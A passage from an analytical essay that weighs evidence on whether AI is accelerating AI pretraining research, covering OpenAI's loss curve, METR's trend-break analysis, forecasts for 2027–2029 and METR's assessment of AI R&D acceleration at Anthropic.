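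But 9% is an average, so the later points could have brought much more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points had brought 2% each, the last eight would have needed to bring about 17% each to reach the same fourfold total, and 17% is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

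### The parts of research that AI can't hurry

Sceptics about a large speed-up, Lambert among them, can grant that AI writes code brilliantly. Their argument is that research also contains slow steps, and that these come to dominate once everything else is fast. If a share f of research time can't be sped up and AI makes the rest run s times faster, then:

total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f)/s + f)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the time in a 100-day project is fixed and AI does the other half ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If only a fifth of the time is fixed, it takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. An infinitely fast AI would raise those speedups only to 2 and 5 times.

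许 reports in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* that Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI who now runs a start-up called Core Automation, said cutting an experiment from a month to a day would be a 30-fold acceleration. Achieving that would require shortening every part of the experiment. If the training run takes ten of the thirty days and AI makes only the other twenty days' work 30 times faster, the experiment still takes almost eleven days, which is a 2.8-fold acceleration.

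Judgement may be slow too. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that much more research needn't mean faster progress. The number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, but it wasn't clear that the field's central ideas were being replaced any faster. Researchers concentrate on whatever is popular. They neglected neural networks for decades, and have now built on the transformer for most of a decade despite its known limitations. A million automated researchers trained on that literature might concentrate on the same ideas.

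Tadepalli similarly criticizes the simple compounding model for treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. The model implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tworek attributes the crowding to how hard it was to try alternatives to the transformer. Researchers had to write difficult code, then win approval for the computing power to test it at scale, and many ideas were abandoned before reaching that stage. AI agents remove much of the coding work. Tworek concedes that they are still poor at open-ended exploration and at framing precise hypotheses, but expects the whole process, from idea to test, to be automated in about two years.

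So the share f can change. A good researcher stops bad runs early and learns more from small experiments. If AI can do the same, it reduces the time that looked fixed. Forecasters disagree mainly about how far thinking can replace computing power.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how easily research staff and computing power can replace each other, known as their elasticity of substitution. Developers can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

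Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for labor should respond by buying far more of it per employee, and these companies did. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion even without more hardware.

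They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model more than they need raw computing power. Those experiments have become more expensive, because the best models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, computing power is a hard bottleneck, and an explosion could happen only if human researchers alone could have set one off.

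The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and they include only 27 observations, one per company per year. The second result is also less reliable because Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap is so large that the estimate of zero should carry little weight.

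A common middle assumption is that extra thinking always helps, but by less and less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper about technology in general, gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in American data. With that weight, ten times as much thinking yields five times as much research effort (10^0.7). In AI, computing takes a much larger share of spending. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If thinking is given that weight instead, ten times as much of it yields only 2.2 times as much effort.

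### How far past progress depended on scale

Growing computing power may also have made past ideas look better than they were. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without some of the main improvements of the period. Together, those improvements made training less than ten times more efficient.

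Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, a kind of network language researchers commonly used before it. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a fairly easy target for loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured in logarithms.

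To a sceptic, this suggests that much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from the growth of data centres. If developers' stock of chips stopped growing, new algorithms would bring smaller gains, however many AI researchers were looking for them. The 88% figure rests on a long extrapolation, though, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern model's size.

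But the transformer is almost as good evidence for the other side. An eightfold advantage was visible in models small enough for a university group to train, so an AI system searching for better designs could have noticed it without a giant experiment. OpenAI also owns or rents an enormous number of chips, and a method that helps only at large scale would still help its next large model. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger machines because they were planning for larger machines. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

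### A burst needs much less than an explosion

Pachocki's warning does not require r above 1 or a laboratory without people. The avalanche he wrote of could eventually stop. In the illustration where the first doubling takes six months, efficiency quadruples in 10 to 13 months at every value of r in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total cost falls by a factor of 1.8, then progress stalls until AI can help with the other process. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to cost instead of time. In a separate model, Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples. AI quickly picks the apples it can reach, then soon runs into diminishing returns, though a better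 AI model could reach higher. Pachocki's account of mathematics, where solutions came quickly once a model was good enough, fits this picture closely.

A modest speed-up could matter a great deal for OpenAI now. The company has an unreleased model with a log-perplexity of 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Under the loss formula given earlier, with the same exponent of 0.15, reducing that to 0.70 takes 1.7 times as much computing power if the floor is 0.30, and 6.4 times as much if the floor is 0.60. Better methods can substitute for the extra computing power. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, better methods alone would close the gap in about 20 months with the 0.60 floor. That would fall to 11 months if AI made research 1.8 times faster, which is the gain when half of all research time is fixed.

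That would move the date from the summer of 2028 to the autumn of 2027. The figures are rough, and the starting pace may be too low, since Cotra and Denain found loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026 than before. Not everyone would call a 1.8-fold gain an avalanche. But even under a sceptic's model, OpenAI would reach the edge of the range that worries Pachocki in 2027, the year he named.

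The better objection to Pachocki's 2027 date is that AI may speed up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many more. Some of the "fundamental" advances in Pachocki's warning also take many resources to test. AI could therefore transform much of the work at OpenAI in 2027 while the need for large experiments still holds back pretraining.

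### The dated forecasts

The best-known forecast built on compounding is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move that transition to somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

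Their group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its dates several times. One of its milestones is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved up Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029. A company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

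By 10 November the group had revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The main reason for the revision was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times faster. If half of research time can't be shortened, the other half must be running nearly six times faster to produce that overall gain.

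This forecast deserves attention but not too much trust. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The group was sensible to change its dates, but a model that was so wrong so recently is a weak guide to the following year. The group's methods also rely on the same few observations, so their rough agreement on 2027 and 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at between 1.3 and 3, and a true figure near the low end would reverse much of the revision.

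Other forecasters chose different milestones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about AI that could build its own successor. In a METR pilot study, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered questions about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
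|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | November 2026 | A burst of basic advances in pretraining | Conceivable as soon as 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
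| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot panel | August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |

The METR panel's question, whether growth in effective compute would triple, is the closest to Pachocki's warning. A tripling would count as a burst under any definition, and it does not require a particular kind of AI researcher. The panel thought it unlikely, but answered before any of the 2026 evidence existed.

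Some of the other milestones could come years after a speedup in pretraining. An AI system could be very good at lowering a loss score and still be a mediocre negotiator or teacher. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that most jobs need. Pachocki could be right about 2027 even if Lifland and colleagues are wrong about white-collar work and Patel is wrong about 2030.

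Forecasters also disagree partly because they made their forecasts at different times. Clark's forecast dates from May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Patel wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

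## Whether pretraining has already sped up, and why

According to OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining had already begun to speed up in 2026, which makes a burst of progress in 2027 easier to believe. The company's chart gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Four of the values below come from 自由時報, and the GPT-4o value is the one The Rupture Brief cites.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Fall since the row above |
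|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 0.073 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 0.009 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Internal model | Unreleased on 22 November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.029 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Nearly all of the fall from GPT-4o came in 2026, though the table makes it look gradual. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was still close to GPT-4, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is an exception. It scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later, because it was a larger model.

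All 13 scores come from the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the company used this kind of code to test GPT-4.5. Models trained on most of the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants, so a high score may reflect memory. Private code avoids this if OpenAI also keeps near-copies of it out of training. Because OpenAI adopted this kind of test before 2026, it can't have chosen it to produce an impressive curve for that year. But overfeed.news reports that the scores are for OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", so the company may have changed the sample since then.

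### METR's two lines

Two days after the essay appeared, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published METR's analysis of the chart. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

before the break: loss = L − b₁ × (t − T)

after the break: loss = L − b₂ × (t − T)

T is the date of the break, L is the loss on that date, and b₁ and b₂ are how much the loss falls each year. A program tries many combinations of these four numbers and keeps the one that brings the lines closest to the points. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. These results do not depend on the most striking point on the chart, the unreleased model, because METR left it out of the fit.

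If the second line ends near GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss was about 0.88 in February and fell by 0.12 in nine months. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken more than five years.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the break itself, because the fit estimates four numbers from only about a dozen points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The first line also averages the 0.073 drop in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with more than two years in which the loss barely moved, apart from GPT-4.5. METR's ratio therefore compares 2026 with a period that was mostly flat. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.041 a year, and the 2026 rate is a little under four times that.

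### Could the measurement be misleading?

Random error is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.12, even though Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The error in an average is roughly the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. If the surprise per token has a standard deviation of 2 and the sample has only 100,000 tokens, the error is 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. The true error would be larger, perhaps several times so, because tokens in the same file resemble one another. But OpenAI ran every model on the same tokens, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between models.

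A small sample is more worrying if it is unrepresentative. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from mundane decisions such as how much code to include in the training text. Training on more code usually lowers a model's loss on code, even if the model is no better at predicting a history book. If OpenAI changed its training mix in 2026 to build better programming tools, part of the fall in loss would reflect specialisation. The sample could also contain code written by OpenAI's models, which later models trained on similar output would predict unusually well. A second curve measured on ordinary prose written by people would help rule out both problems.

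OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut a passage into fewer, longer tokens. This raises the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good.

If the new tokenizer produces 3 per cent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 on the old tokens, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.036 instead of 0.009. Before 2026, the loss would then have fallen by about 0.03 per year, and METR's ratio would drop from seven to about five. The correction would therefore reduce the acceleration but not remove it. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026.

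The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. The dates could distort the curve, because METR used release dates and a company may finish pretraining a model many months before releasing it. Suppose OpenAI finished two base models twelve months apart, then released the first after eight months and the second after five. The releases would be only nine months apart, so a fall of 0.12 between the models would look like 0.16 a year instead of 0.12. A company that shortened the delay between pretraining and release would therefore appear to be improving its pretraining faster than it was.

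Together, the tokenizer and the dates could plausibly bring the ratio down to the low end of METR's range, but a fall of 0.12 is too large for either to fully explain. A change in the share of code is harder to rule out as the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, since Anthropic measured different models on different text. METR added a comparison to its analysis after Kaplan published the curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling, so the same pace in 2026 would look like a sharper break at OpenAI.

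Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels, because each company uses its own test text and tokenizer. Even the slopes are not strictly comparable, because the same model improvement can lower the loss by 0.05 on one text and 0.10 on another. It is safer to compare each company's 2026 pace with its own earlier pace.

That comparison makes it less likely that OpenAI's break is purely an artefact, because a similar artefact would have had to affect Anthropic in the same year. It also suggests that OpenAI's break combines a moderate speed-up that both companies share with a recovery from a stall that Anthropic did not have.

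### Better methods, more computing power, or a backlog?

A user called gw on the forum LessWrong proposed something close to a stall followed by a recovery. *gw's Shortform* (2026) faults METR for leaving out what gw considers "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods, then fixed the problem and used all of those methods at once in a model internally named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, very near METR's break. OpenAI also had computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining, which allowed a few larger training runs in quick succession.

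gw checks the timing too. Five or six months seem to separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, or from a close relative of it. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another one. This is a test the explanation could have failed, though not a very demanding one, and gw does not claim that the account is certainly true.

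OpenAI's own statements support the same conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "years of research and big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. 自由時報 reports that Pachocki attributes the company's 2026 progress mainly to long-term research and computing power, and says automation has so far played a smaller part. He has little reason to understate automation's role, since a large contribution from AI would strengthen his warning.

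The loss formula given earlier helps to show whether ordinary progress could be enough. With an exponent of 0.15, going from 0.88 to 0.761 takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.30, and about 40 times as much if the floor is 0.60. If better methods triple efficiency each year, nine months of them supply a factor of 2.3. OpenAI would have to find the rest by using more computing power:

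| Floor | Total needed | From better methods at the usual pace | Left for larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.6 times | 2.3 times | 2 times |
| 0.60 | 40 times | 2.3 times | 17 times |

Doubling the size of a training run is routine. A 17-fold increase in nine months would be extraordinary for a company that had been scaling steadily, but less extraordinary for one that had put off larger runs for two years and also had untried methods it could use. The steep fall in 2026 could therefore have happened without researchers finding new methods any faster than before.

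Better training text could also have sped up pretraining, without any change to the model's design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using many combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare the models by loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data, and that data varied. Better text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes.

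Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 44 over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, roughly two million times fewer than common estimates for GPT-4, so the proportions may be quite different at OpenAI's scale. Still, their result makes it plausible that a good part of any speed-up in pretraining comes from choosing and cleaning text.

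OpenAI's chart doesn't separate these causes, but the company could do so by plotting the same results against training computation instead of date, as Raschka would like. If GPT-6.2 Astra lay on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger runs would explain the fall. If it lay well below that curve, better methods or better training text would have to explain the difference.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a more exact calculation and asks companies to publish the data for it. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale. But some methods work better in larger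 runs, so the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain from methods alone is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the 3.3-fold gain depended on the larger run.

The second number matters more for Pachocki's warning, because better methods found by AI would raise it even if OpenAI's stock of chips stayed the same. The competing explanations also imply different outcomes for 2027. If gw is right about a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used its stored-up methods and spare chips. If the cause is the growth of data centres, the fall should continue for as long as they keep growing. If AI is taking over more of the research, the fall should speed up.

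### A break in loss without a break in ability

By the usual measures, finished models have not begun improving much faster, as one might expect them to if pretraining sped up sevenfold. In a 5 December research note described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR point out that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own has a matching break in trend in 2026.

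Two years earlier, progress in AI capabilities sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began to rise 40 per cent faster that October. Epoch AI connects the change with the rise of reasoning models and the industry's growing use of reinforcement learning.

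Kinniment and colleagues suggest that a model's ability depends both on its base model and on how well it uses extra output tokens, such as a long chain of thought. Both indices let models use many tokens. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved mainly through longer and better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and mainly through better base models in 2026, while their scores on the indices kept rising at a steady rate. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits both mismatches, but no one has yet shown that progress in reasoning slowed enough in 2026 to offset the gain in pretraining.

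The indices could also be not sensitive enough to detect a change this recent. Few models have come out since February, and a test can't measure how much better the best model is when most new models get nearly everything right. The lack of a break in the indices is weak evidence against a sudden jump in overall progress in 2026.

Equal drops in loss don't necessarily represent equal progress. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports Pachocki's warning that small improvements could amount to large leaps near the loss floor, whose value is unknown. By the same formula, if the floor is 0.60, going from 0.88 to 0.85 takes about 2.1 times as much effective compute, while going from 0.76 to 0.73 takes about 4 times as much. If the floor is 0.30, the two steps take about 1.4 and 1.6 times as much. Technical progress may therefore be speeding up even if the line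 on OpenAI's chart is straight.

The capabilities users care about may not follow effective compute either. Models improve steadily from the start on some tasks, but on others they do no better than guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, then improve quickly. KIberblick also cites Google DeepMind research, published in January, showing that a model with lower perplexity isn't necessarily better. METR's factor of seven measures how fast one score is falling, so it is a poor guide to how much faster AI is becoming useful or dangerous.

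### How soon the loss could reach 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The dates below come from simple arithmetic on OpenAI's scores and METR's slopes, and are not a forecast by either organisation. The row for four times the old rate uses the low end of METR's range.

| Starting point and yearly fall | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
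| 0.732, falling by 0.156 (2026 rate) | 2.5 months, February 2027 | 4 months, March 2027 |
| 0.732, falling by 0.088 (four times the old rate) | 4.4 months, April 2027 | 7 months, June 2027 |
| 0.732, falling by 0.022 (old rate) | 1.5 years, spring 2028 | 2.4 years, spring 2029 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, falling by 0.156 | 4.7 months, April 2027 | 6.2 months, May 2027 |

OpenAI could therefore enter the range in early 2027 without further speed-up. Better methods alone would take much longer (20 months with a floor of 0.60), because the 2026 rate also includes the effect of larger training runs.

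The first three rows start from a single unreleased model, which is a weak basis. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI finished pretraining it, how much computing power it took or whether the company will ever release it. These rows also combine a score from before release with METR's slope, which is based on release dates. The last row avoids this mismatch by starting from a released model, and the dates move back by about two months. Models also arrive at uneven intervals. OpenAI may train nothing larger for half a year, or it may already have an undisclosed model below 0.70.

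The loss can't keep falling in a straight line for long. If the floor is 0.60, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach it in about ten months, and no model can reach the floor. It is more realistic to assume that effective compute keeps multiplying at the rate the formula implies for February to November 2026. The loss would then reach 0.70 in three months if the floor is 0.30, and in four and a half months if it is 0.60. It would reach 0.68 in five and eight months respectively, which means by the summer of 2027 even with the higher floor.

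Those dates would also slip if gw is right and the backlog runs out. But if OpenAI reaches 0.70 next spring, that alone won't confirm Pachocki's warning about AI-driven research, because the 2026 pace is already enough to get there.

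## What AI systems contribute to training research today

The most direct evidence of how much of the work AI did comes from people inside OpenAI, since a falling loss doesn't measure it. In interviews for a company report published in November, researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. But when asked about a sample of the ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

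If these accounts are right, AI's role in pretraining grew from one model to the next, as one would expect from Pachocki's warning. But "helped generate" is vague. Codex may have proposed something nobody had thought of, or it may have run the test that persuaded a researcher to trust a hunch. Interviews also can't establish how much an insight lowered the loss, though OpenAI could measure this by training small models with and without each one. Pachocki credits long-term research and computing power more than automation for the company's 2026 progress. The interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

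### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September, the same day as *An Alien Mind*. In it, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. A burst in 2027 would come before OpenAI expects to have that system.

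The claim about the intern is weaker than it may sound, because a system that "can" do a task may still fail at it most of the time. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, but needing it this often takes up a lot of a supervisor's day.

A second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. The October figures in the table come from that report, as The Rundown AI reported them.

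| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Use grew from a low base. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by October the heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000 a day.

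*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's measurement as agents doing three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher. But OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, which is easy to misread as output. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

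The success rates are more informative, since they concern tasks that researchers wanted done. The 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. But the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from none to 39% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

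That is an extreme case, and the bias could also go in the opposite direction. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, as well as more monitoring of training runs. Better models probably account for a good part of the improvement, but the published rates aren't enough to determine how much. In the September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

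Troubleshooting is the clearest case of agents removing an obstacle. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved instead.

Agents do much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in all six between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. Token counts probably understate planning somewhat, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment takes thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set its research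 priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let outsiders examine its research more closely. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

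The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR said it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

METR based part of this judgement on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which avoids the distortion that release dates may cause in OpenAI's loss curve.

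METR puts a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 estimate. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was. But scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

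When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not happen.

None of these figures measures pretraining by itself. AECI scores finished models, so the acceleration could have come mostly from better reinforcement learning rather than better base models. Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence that this happened, because any change in 2026 is less clear there than at OpenAI. METR's finding is good evidence that AI research as a whole can speed up, but weaker evidence for the burst Pachocki warns about.

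### Why METR credits AI, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train each model. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

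Most of the argument for the 80% is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

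Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the part of the finding that matters most here. They have some reason to, since METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of those conclusions matched his own, though he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. But the 80% figure is still a guess based on ambiguous evidence, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

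Anthropic had been slower to acknowledge the change publicly. In a document published in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

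### How much faster are the researchers?

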